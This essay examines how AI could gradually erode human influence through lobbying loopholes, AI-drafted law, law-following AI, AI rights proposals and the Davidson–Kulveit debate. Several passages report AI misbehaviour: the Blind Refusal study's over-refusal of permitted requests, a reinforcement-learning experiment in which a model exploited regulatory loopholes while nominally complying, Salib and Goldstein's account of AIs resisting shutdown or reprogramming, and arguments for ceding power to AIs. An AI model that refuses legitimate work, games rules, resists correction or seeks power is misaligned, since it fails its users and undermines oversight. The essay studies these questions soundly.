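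Courts have not settled whether AI output is protected speech in its own right. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 the trial judge declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and took seriously the idea that protected speech requires a human who chose to express something. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question. Among scholars, Peter Salib has argued that AI outputs are not protected speech, while Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think the First Amendment usually covers them, partly because people have a right to receive information.

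This dispute matters less than it seems to for most of the influence described so far, because a letter that AI writes and a lobbyist signs is the lobbyist's speech. It matters more for a chatbot that talks to millions of people without anyone reviewing its words. If its output is not speech, a legislature could much more freely regulate what the chatbot tells voters. That might prevent manipulation, but it would also let the party in power decide which political arguments chatbots may make.

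Other democracies protect political speech but limit political spending more tightly. Britain bans paid political adverts on television and radio, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013 by nine votes to eight. The amount of influence AI can lawfully buy therefore varies a lot between countries.

### Rules that count human hours

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is meant to let the public see who is paying to influence the government. The U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid by a client, contacts officials more than once for that client, and spends at least 20% of their time working for the client on lobbying over a three-month period. Research and preparation count towards the 20% if they support a contact with an official. A company that does its own lobbying must register only if at least one employee meets this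 definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) also exempts a company that spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying.

If a company's own staff sent the 535 memos to Congress in one quarter without AI, the work would take 1,605 hours, about as much as three full-time employees work in a quarter. With AI, one employee could check each memo for ten minutes. That would take 89 hours, or 17% of a 520-hour quarter, so the employee wouldn't legally count as a lobbyist. The cost, $9,184, is also below the registration threshold. The company could send a tailored memo to every voting member of Congress without registering, as long as it did little other lobbying.

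Before AI, the company could have avoided registering by dividing the work among 16 employees, but few companies would have bothered. It would probably have to register if it also wanted the 535 half-hour meetings, because they would take one person about 268 hours. The gap is smaller for outside firms too. The 20% test covers only the time someone spends on that client, so a person at a lobbying firm whose only work for the client is lobbying easily exceeds 20%. A firm is exempt only if the client pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter.

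Many AI-written messages would not count as lobbying contacts, however long they took, because the U.S. Code excludes written comments in public proceedings and material distributed to the public. A campaign like CiviClick's could therefore flood a federal agency's comment process, and that alone would not require anyone to register under lobbying law.

Lobbyists who register mostly follow the rules. GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimates that in the year to mid-2024, 97% of new registrants filed the required reports for the quarter in which they first registered. That figure doesn't cover anyone who never had to register. In January 2026, Representative Delia Ramirez and three colleagues introduced the *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would extend the law to more individuals and activities. A wider definition of who counts as a lobbyist would still miss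 work done by AI rather than by an individual. A rule based on the number of contacts or the money spent would work better, although the spending threshold would have to be low because AI makes lobbying cheaper.

Rules that let people hold officials to account can also depend on the official being human. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical warden who punishes a prisoner by withholding his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal law that applies to any "person" who violates constitutional rights while using state power. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, there would be no such person to sue, and the state might be immune.

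### Telling people that AI was involved

Some newer laws deal with AI directly. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks.

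Article 50 also requires publishers to disclose when AI has written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is sensible in one way, because a label on everything AI had touched would soon mean little. But it also lets a large organisation, such as a trade association, have AI write 500 opinion articles, pay an editor to read them, and publish them without a label.

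California has had a narrower law since 2019. It bans using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The law doesn't limit how much a bot can argue if it discloses that it is a bot, and persuading an official to change a regulation doesn't count as influencing a vote in an election.

Under these laws, people learn that they are dealing with AI, but usually not who is paying for it or what that party wants. The second kind of information may be more useful. In the disclosure experiment described earlier, people became harder to persuade when they learned that a chatbot intended to persuade them, while labeling it as AI had little effect.

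### Rewriting the rules

Companies can also lawfully change a law that limits them. In 2019 California passed a law that would have classified many drivers for apps such as Uber and Lyft as employees, entitled to benefits such as overtime pay. The companies and their allies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them treat the drivers as contractors. About 59% of voters approved it in 2020. The measure also required a seven-eighths majority in the legislature for most later amendments. Voters made the final decision, but they could only accept or reject a text that the companies had paid for.

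AI companies are now lobbying over the rules for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes how the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman and technology executives met President Trump at the White House on 10 December 2025 and successfully pressed for measures to maintain America's lead in AI, including more exports of AI chips. The next day, Trump signed an executive order meant to thwart state regulation of AI. The order must have taken longer than a day to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that the meeting caused it. In March 2026 the administration published a framework for AI policy, and lobbyists told Bloomberg Government (*K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress*, 2026) that they would now focus more on the lawmakers who could carry it out or block it.

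A simple calculation shows how small changes could accumulate. Suppose that lawmakers and agencies revise 5% of all rules each year, and that 60% of the revisions follow a draft from whichever party has the most resources. These numbers are invented. The party then shapes 3% of rules a year, so any given rule has a 97% chance of escaping its influence in that year. After 20 years, the share it has shaped is

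1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46, or about 46%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the same party has the most resources throughout, that every rule is equally likely to come up for revision each year, and that nobody reverses the party's changes.

| Assumptions | Share of rules after 20 years |
|---|---|
| As above | 46% |
| The party wins 50% of revisions instead of 60% | 40% |
| The party wins 30% of revisions | 26% |
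| Lawmakers revise 10% of rules a year instead of 5% | 71% |
| Later revisions by others erase the party's changes | 38% |
| Lawmakers revise every rule exactly once | 60% |
| Lawmakers revise the same 5% of rules every year | 5% |

The last row may be closer to reality than the first, since legislatures return to taxes and defence every year and leave many old statutes alone. But those rules may also matter most. Allowing reversals makes a bigger difference over longer periods, because the party's share would eventually approach 100% without them but could never exceed 60% with them.

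The calculation doesn't isolate the effect of AI either. If the richest party already won 50% of revisions before AI, a rise to 60% would add only about six percentage points over 20 years. Faster revision could matter more, and several governments want AI to speed up rulemaking. A party can also shape a rule without taking influence from people. It might have fixed a typing error, or proposed something that most voters wanted and could have stopped.

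### Would law-following AI help?

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would remain loyal to its principal, but only within the law. Before deployment in the most sensitive roles, it would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law.

The proposal targets lawless AI, especially AI used by officials. In one scenario from the article, a president who is losing an election orders military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers might refuse such an order, and a law-following agent would have to. That refusal would replace part of the implicit control that people lose when a government no longer needs human staff. But the agent would still carry out a lawful order that many human officials would resist, such as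 preparing a thousand technically valid objections to a rival party's voter-registration drive.

Lawful political influence is outside the proposal's main aim, but the preprint of *Law-Following AI* addresses part of the problem. It warns that law-following agents would have a strong incentive to look for gaps that lawmakers would want to close if they knew about them, and it asks how governments could find and fix such gaps quickly. The research agenda in the published version omits this question. It also omits whether the First Amendment would limit rules on what agents can say about breaking the law, and how to stop autocratic governments from using law-following AI for repression.

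The paper considers how the meaning of a law could change. An agent that is unsure whether something is legal might predict what a court would decide. The paper says this prediction shouldn't rely on the agent's own ability to bribe judges, hide evidence or talk the president into a pardon. But an agent could also change the prediction lawfully, by choosing favourable test cases as the gym chain did. The paper also raises the concern that a single judge's ruling could alter the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggests giving such disputes to panels of three judges picked at random from around the country.

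One argument for aligning AI with law instead of with a developer's values is that elected legislatures make law and independent courts interpret it. This argument is good today, but it would become weaker if AI agents working for a few companies wrote most of the bills, comments and legal briefs. An AI that faithfully obeyed the resulting law would then be enforcing those companies' preferences.

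Strict obedience could also make laws harder to change. People have often exposed unjust laws by breaking them, as Black students did in 1960 when they sat at lunch counters reserved for white customers. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and they don't want AI to obey every law perfectly. Participants at a workshop that O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe said automatic compliance could make rarely enforced rules apply everywhere, even where legislators never expected them to.

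Current models may already be too deferential to rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority to do so. In 19,430 evaluations, the models gave usable help only 24.6% of the time. They helped with 4.2% of the control cases, so whether a rule deserved obedience made some difference. But even when helping posed no separate danger, they refused about 60% of requests.

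### Giving AIs rights

Other proposals would give AIs a stake in the legal system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein want to prevent violent conflict between humans and AIs whose goals differ from ours. Under current law, they argue, a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI will want to resist. Each side then does best by disabling the other first, even though both would prefer peace. Threatening to punish the AI would do little good, because it already expects to lose everything. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it would have something to lose and a reason to keep trading.

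Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights such as voting for this to work. AIs would then lack one form of explicit control, but like corporations, which can't vote either, they could use money and the right to make contracts to hire lobbyists, pay for research and fund lawsuits. Salib and Goldstein recognise the worry that AIs would use their rights to gain power, but argue that this is less likely to lead to harm than it seems. They also say that once AIs have rights, the law could impose duties on them and punish them for violence, fraud or "self-empowerment". A duty against self-empowerment might cover otherwise lawful lobbying, but legislators would have to decide how much influence was too much, and do so before AIs had enough influence to stop them. Some US states, including Utah, have taken the opposite approach and barred AI from legal personhood.

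Assadi's proposal for AI property rights is also meant to prevent violence. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he says he is concerned with a "violent robot revolution". He would give rights only to AIs with fairly stable goals, which he thinks current models lack. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, so he shares its commercial interest in automation.

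Unlike most people whose arguments rely on law, Assadi considers the possibility that the majority will change it. In his Alaska example, the other states could lawfully take everything Alaskans own, but hold back for fear of being next. AIs that own property would have the same fear. Filan objected that AIs could take property only from those who don't do useful work. Assadi replied that a useful AI may later become obsolete, so it would not want to set a precedent that useless owners can lose everything.

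This argument works best against sudden and total confiscation, such as Assadi's example of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks seized nearly all land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%. The argument works less well against small changes. Suppose legislators imposed an annual tax of 3% on the value of land that its owner did not use for production. A family that sold some land every year to pay the tax would have about 54% of it left after 20 years. The tax would hardly affect productive AIs, and investors would probably not panic. An AI that expected to become obsolete might oppose the tax, as Assadi's argument suggests, but it might also expect to sell its land before then.

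Even perfectly secure property would not protect people's political influence. A family could keep all its land and still have no say over the rules for schools, policing or AI. Assadi's argument gives AIs a reason to leave human property alone, but no similar reason to listen to human voters.

### Could AIs follow the purpose of a law?

A natural response to loopholes is to train AI to follow a law's purpose as well as its text. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI around legal principles and methods as well as legal rules. These methods could include the ones judges use to interpret unclear statutes.

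Experiments suggest that ordinary training can push in the opposite direction. Liu, Mou and colleagues built 72 simulated settings, each with its own regulations (*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, 2026). In 32 of these settings, they removed amendments that had closed known loopholes in a real rule. One was a US rule that lets executives trade their company's shares under a plan made in advance. Some executives had made such plans shortly before bad news came out.

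The researchers then trained a language model by reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to plans with better outcomes. They never asked it to look for loopholes. Each time it found one, they patched the rules and continued training. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. It often complied with the rules while defeating their purpose, and patching led it to subtler loopholes instead of stopping it.

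The training made less difference than this may suggest, since an untrained copy of the model found 54% of the same loopholes with the same number of attempts. The model may also have read about some of the real cases, although it found planted loopholes in invented settings too. Another AI simulated the results, so the experiment doesn't show that the plans would work in real life. Legislators could use the same method to find loopholes in a bill before passing it.

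Liu and colleagues also found that models tended to refuse openly harmful requests, but rarely refused when asked only to get the best result under the rules. Together with *Blind Refusal*, this suggests that a tenant who asks for help evading an absurd rule may get a refusal, while a company that asks for the most profitable plan may get one that exploits a loophole. The two studies used different models and tasks, so someone would need to test both requests on the same model to confirm this.

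Courts already apply a law's purpose in some areas. US tax law, for example, can deny a benefit to a transaction that has no real economic point apart from saving tax. *Can we rely on law* explains that broad standards such as "substance over form" discourage people from inventing edge cases, but give less guidance to people acting in good faith and move authority from the lawmaker to the judge. If an AI agent applies the standard before anyone goes to court, some of that authority moves from the judge to the company that trained the agent.

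The Lobbying Disclosure Act shows how hard the choice can be. Congress wrote the Act's purpose into the U.S. Code, stating that responsible government requires public awareness of paid lobbyists' efforts. An agent that followed this purpose might tell the company with 535 memos to register, even though its employee spent only 17% of the quarter on them. But Congress also chose the 20% threshold, presumably to spare people who lobby only occasionally, and the company could reasonably say it was following that purpose. If its agent insisted on registration, the company might switch to one that didn't.

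Someone has to choose between such readings. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, who keeps to the law's words, or a purposivist, who gives more weight to its aim. They point out that developers would make this choice for a huge number of cases at once. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers have largely ignored how differently AI systems can read the same written rule, and looks for ways to revise rules so that these systems read them more consistently. That would make AI more predictable, but a model could still consistently misread what a legislature wanted.

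Lawmakers could answer some of these questions themselves by attaching worked examples to a statute, such as whether 89 hours of checking AI-written memos should count as lobbying, and updating them when agents find new gaps. Courts could still overrule a developer's reading of the law. But neither the examples nor the court rulings would make an AI refuse to lobby. The First Amendment exists partly so that people can ask their government to change its rules, and an agent that drafts 10,000 amendments for a paying client can claim to be serving that purpose.

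## If people still own the machines and cast the votes, is influence really lost?

The client who pays for 10,000 amendments is a person, or a company that people own. Tom Davidson's main objection to Kulveit and colleagues, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that aligned AIs must still have people in charge of them, since "aligned" roughly means doing what those people want. Owners would collect the income that workers lose, and presidents and chief executives would keep their positions. Most people might lose a great deal of influence, but they would lose it to other people. Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

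### Where the income goes

Davidson replies that if AI takes over paid work, the money people once earned as wages becomes income from capital, which humans own. Like the commenter who questioned Barnett, he doubts that AIs' wages would stay far above the cost of running them. If an AI accountant earned $100 a day and cost $20 a day to run, companies would add copies until the pay fell close to $20, leaving the AI almost nothing to save. If AIs kept earning more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

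One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that the same argument would imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. But some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage, and some AIs might do the same. The co-author also expected AI income to be as hard to tax as corporate income, because an AI could blur the line between its own consumption and its business expenses. Davidson accepted that wages wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but thought they might come close.

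This dispute matters only if AIs can keep what they earn. As long as the law treats AIs as property, Davidson is right that the income goes to humans, but he also says that only a small fraction of humans own much capital. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold almost nine-tenths of household-owned shares, according to the Federal Reserve.

Kulveit doubts that ownership would protect even people who have some. It is hard to hold a fair share of a rapidly changing economy, because the most valuable companies may be new and private. A co-author pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter replied that these restrictions would limit AIs at least as much as people, so they give AIs no advantage. But they would help the humans who are allowed to invest pull ahead of everyone else.

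People who live on investments also depend more on the state to protect their property. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a stake in the stock market, and legally require them to spend only the returns. At a return of 5%, a stake of $200,000 would pay $10,000 a year (both figures are invented). This would protect people's incomes better than their influence, because people who own shares through an index fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. A later government could also repeal the law.

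### Would officials stay in charge?

Davidson finds it even harder to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose control. With truthful AI advisers, they would learn in advance that a policy was going to make them lose power. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He asks what exactly would happen to Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies.

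Kulveit replied that people often keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it descends from bodies that collected customs for the Crown in about the thirteenth century. Kings had a lot of say over that money then, but the monarch has almost none now. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it.

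He also posed a dilemma about whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the government as an institution, humans may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves a particular person, such as the president, the republic has become something like a personal dictatorship. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an outcome like the first, in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority but lose actual power. Each decision that bypasses human judgment leaves institutions less able to exercise it next time.

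Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. A co-author thought some would foresee it and accept it, taking a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI have their domain afterwards. Another participant said that political leaders already choose bad advisers, so they might not choose truthful AIs to advise them.

The example of the kings may also weaken Kulveit's argument. A commenter pointed out that the kings could see they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to others. If this is the right comparison, officials would fight to keep their power, and the result would look more like a conventional AI takeover.

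Davidson's objection therefore holds up fairly well for the people at the top. One side of Kulveit's dilemma is the power concentration that Davidson predicts, and the other requires leaders to let their authority go when they could still reclaim it. But everyone else would lose influence either way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a condition for both men's forecasts, arguing that concentrated power is not in itself permanent disempowerment and that anyone predicting the latter has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

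### How one remedy can create another problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people usually expect to keep institutions in check can also spread harm. Governments regulate markets, and newspapers and voters criticise governments, but tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Relying on one institution to fix another can also leave people more exposed to the one they rely on.

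| Problem | Remedy | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces paid work | The state taxes AI and pays everyone an income | People depend on a state that no longer depends on them |
| AI-made culture harms people | The state regulates culture | The state gains power over what voters see and believe |
| The state stops listening to citizens | Voters get more direct power | Whoever shapes public opinion gains power over the state |

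The first remedy also gives the state leverage it didn't have before, since it could threaten to stop the payments.

Davidson had a good reply. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well now, so why wouldn't their connections keep them that way? A simple calculation helps to show what the answer depends on. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and that each point lost in the economy costs them half a point of political influence, and vice versa. They lose 5 points politically, which costs them another 2.5 points economically, and so on. The total economic loss is

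10 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 13.3 points,

and the political loss is half of that, about 6.7 points. The connection makes things worse, but the losses stop. If each point lost cost 1.1 points on the other side, they would grow with every round until people had no influence left. A gain would spread in the same way, so the connections alone don't favour decline.

Kulveit and colleagues think a decline in human influence is more likely because AI pushes every institution in the same direction. Companies adopt AI to make money, states adopt it to compete with other states, and individuals adopt it because they find it useful or enjoy its company. These incentives are a reason to expect initial losses, but nobody has measured how strongly a loss in one area causes losses in another, so we don't know whether the losses would die out or grow.

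Culture could also change first. The co-author who raised the hundred-year bargain worried less about missing out on a basic income than about the spread of the idea that people should hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition could encourage this idea even if people kept their wealth. He would call this pressure to adopt misaligned AI, since aligned AI would keep serving people after they handed over power. But the co-author expected aligned AI to perform considerably worse than the alternatives. If so, companies might not use it even if they knew how to build it. Davidson's assumption that AIs are aligned then depends on competition as well as research.

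### Could people respond as the problem appears?

An AI takeover or a coup might leave no time to react, but Davidson thinks a gradual loss of influence would give people years to study what was happening, with powerful AI to help them. He would therefore leave most of the work on this problem until then. In the most extreme case, where everyone is about to lose everything, people would also have a very strong reason to act.

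People's ability to act may shrink while their understanding grows. By the time dockworkers have seen what automation does to their port, a strike may no longer stop it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a similar argument in *Position*, where they urge governments to tax the use of AI early, before income from AI removes governments' incentive to look after citizens. Passing the taxes early doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because a government that has lost this incentive could also change how it spends the money.

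The early stages of disempowerment may not look like a problem. If people lost only relative influence, they would have to object to that loss while crime fell and public services improved.

Even if people objected to losing influence, they would have to act together. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* discusses whether coordination gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. In an arms race, AI diplomats might negotiate a treaty or compete to make binding threats first. Davidson imagined another obstacle when he tried to make the best case against his own view. One country's AI can't trust a promise from another country's AI without inspecting its code and training data, but the second country won't allow the inspection because it doesn't trust the first country's AI.

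Davidson still expects coordination to be manageable, partly because he thinks only a few people will hold most of the power. Coordination might then preserve the influence of those few people but not of everyone else, because his reason for optimism assumes everyone else has already lost theirs.

### The backlash of 2026

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback in their account only makes the loss of influence worse. Real societies also push back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won rules on how studios could use it.

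Jedlička's main claim is that the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and could slow, redirect or even reverse its spread. He doesn't predict that the resisters will win. He expects some people to depend on the AI industry for their livelihoods, and these "AI-loyalists" might defend it against those it had displaced. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions.

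Polls from 2026 suggest that Americans are not passive onlookers as AI develops. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% want less. Those who want more include 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but other pollsters found much the same. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults thought so. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Harvard in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

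People also acted on these views, for instance by voting against data centres in November's ballot measures. Nine days after the election, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could someday destroy humanity (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

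Jedlička is right that people notice and resist, but their influence depends on what their resistance changes. The ballot measures changed what companies could build in particular places, though a company that one county turns away can often build in another. The lawsuit has changed nothing so far, and it shows only that four organisations object, not that there is a mass movement. Most voters wanted Congress to regulate the technology, but it had not done so by the time of the election. Swenson notes that Congress may do so now that Democrats have won control. A strong law that survived the industry's lobbying would be good evidence for Jedlička's view.

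The backlash of 2026 shows what people can do while institutions still need them. AI companies currently need building permits, electricity, customers and skilled staff, and politicians need votes and taxes. Hollywood's writers won partly because the studios couldn't yet make good films without them. The machine-breakers of 1812 had much less leverage, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made the offence punishable by death. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly worried about a later period, when AI may also run the police and the army, and the backlash doesn't test that part of their argument.

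### How much influence did people have before AI?

People can't lose influence they never had. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues' framework depends on how well institutions served people before AI, since people need some influence to correct institutions that go wrong. If institutions served people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, their later conclusions and remedies need to be reconsidered.

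The best-known attempt to measure this for American policy is a 2014 paper by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within about four years. They then compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, affluent people (those near the top of the income scale) and major interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

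Critics think this exaggerates the gap. The affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate with a statistical model. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method tends to understate the influence of ordinary people, and that the model explained very little of the variation in outcomes. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

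Gilens and Page anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but thought this was largely because the affluent want them too. By the working definition, that isn't influence, because the outcome wouldn't change if ordinary people alone changed their minds.

Agreement between the middle class and the rich may depend on the need for human workers. Wealthy employers have some reason to support schools, hospitals and roads as long as they need healthy, educated workers. If AI removed that reason, the two groups might disagree more often. In the 2017 figures, the middle class lost to the rich on about 5.5% of all proposals. If they disagreed on 40% of proposals instead of 10%, and the rich still won 53% of the time, the middle class would lose on about 21%. Neither study tested whether dependence on workers explains the agreement, but the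 example shows that people who had little influence before AI could still lose much of what they had.

Workers' share of income has already been falling. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country. This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues put workers' share at around 60% and describe it as stable for over a century, but their measure also counts some of what self-employed people earn.

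Davidson and Kulveit would both expect workers' share of gross income to fall if AI were replacing them, but a fall is weak evidence that this is happening. The share fell from about 58% in 1970 to about 52% in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Gross income also includes tariffs and the wear on equipment, so higher tariffs or more spending on chips that soon become obsolete would lower workers' share even if nobody lost a job. An AI boom can also lower it by raising chipmakers' profits long before AI does much of anyone's work. For now, the money that doesn't go to employees goes to owners and governments, not to AIs, which fits Davidson's forecast of power concentration better than a loss of influence by all humans.

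### Would a peaceful loss be bad?

Handing over a decision doesn't always mean losing influence over it. A patient who lets a surgeon decide where to cut still gets the operation they want, and could have chosen another surgeon. Davidson thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good in the same way, and that refusing to could be a grave mistake. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge of big decisions to leaving a ten-year-old in charge.

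If the AI did what people wanted, noticed when they changed their minds and let them take decisions back, people might have more influence than they do now. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, similarly relies on people keeping the power to vote and to regulate AI. So the dispute with Davidson is mostly about facts, such as whose wishes the AI would follow and whether anyone could overrule it.

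Matthew Barnett accepts a real loss of influence. In a forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argued that AIs' interests may matter morally, and that whether a mind is sentient matters more than whether it is made of cells or silicon. Most people think it is good for children to grow up, become independent and pursue their own goals, provided they do so peacefully and lawfully. Barnett thinks the same should apply to AIs. He also expects humans to gain from trade with them, as many aristocrats gained from industry.

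Ian Turner, another participant, asked what "lawfully" could mean once AIs were far more capable than people, since chimpanzees couldn't have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett answered that the law already protects each of us, even though everyone else combined could easily rob or kill us. But the people who uphold that law need its protection themselves. AIs would need their own reason to protect humans, such as the fear of becoming obsolete that Guive Assadi describes.

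Turner also asked what would happen if AIs were better investors. Suppose humans and AIs each start with half of all wealth, and humans earn 3% a year while AIs earn 6%. After 50 years humans would own about 19% of all wealth, although they would be more than four times as rich as at the start and nobody would have taken anything from them. For Barnett, that could be a good outcome.

The case against Barnett starts from the value of running your own life. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats autonomy as essential to being human, and argues that losing it means giving up decisions about what to believe, whom to love and how to think. This is a strong objection to AI that manipulates people, but a weaker one to Barnett's peaceful future, because most people today make these choices for themselves even though they have almost no effect on national policy.

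Bales (2024) draws a distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that fits the disagreement better. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises it, AI could exercise power over people (domination), reduce their power to get what they want (incapacitation), or take the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Barnett's scenario could avoid domination, and perhaps incapacitation, but it includes disenfranchisement almost by definition. People can object to disenfranchisement without having to support keeping AIs as servants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that controlling oneself is usually good while controlling others is not. The paper looks for ways that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AIs.

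Influence also lets people correct mistakes, including mistakes about AIs. When Europe's aristocrats lost power, the people who gained it could obviously suffer and benefit. Nobody knows whether AIs can. If they can't, humanity could give up its influence without benefiting anyone, and might be unable to get it back. But waiting is also a moral problem if AIs can suffer and benefit, because people would be owning beings whose interests matter. Humans could lessen that problem by protecting AIs from harm while trying to find out, which wouldn't require giving AIs power over everyone else.

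Most people don't want the change that Barnett would accept. Eight in ten American adults think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Barnett could reply that aristocrats wouldn't have voted for their own decline either. Britain's House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws in 1911 only after the government threatened to appoint hundreds of new members. But the voters who benefited could say what they wanted, and politicians had good reason to believe them. If an AI asked for power, it would be much harder to know what the request meant, because its developer could have trained it to ask.

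## How could the loss be measured and limited?

Davidson would postpone most work on gradual disempowerment until the problem starts to appear, which makes sense only if people can tell when that happens. The amount of text AI writes is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of lost influence.

Detecting AI-written text would not show how much a politician directed a law. In 2023 the Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT to help draft a bill regulating systems like it. He disclosed this and wanted all such text to carry a watermark, according to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026). The same year, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance about stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. In both cases a politician had chosen the aim and asked for the text. If another politician filed a bill that a lobbyist had written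 by hand, and never read it, an AI detector would class the bill as fully human, even though the politician had directed none of it.

Counts of AI text show how fast writing habits are changing. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a detector that flagged 0.13% of British written statements from 2021 and 2.1% of those from early 2026. For Swedish motions, the share rose from 0.03% to 6.5% in four years. None of the texts disclosed AI use. To train the detector, the researchers had a model summarise real texts and then write new ones from the summaries, because they expected politicians to start from a few key points. The detector may therefore flag texts in which a politician chose every point and AI only did the writing.

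### What the proposed indicators would show

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in law and policy, the complexity of legislation, the share of widely consumed content made by people, and how well democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

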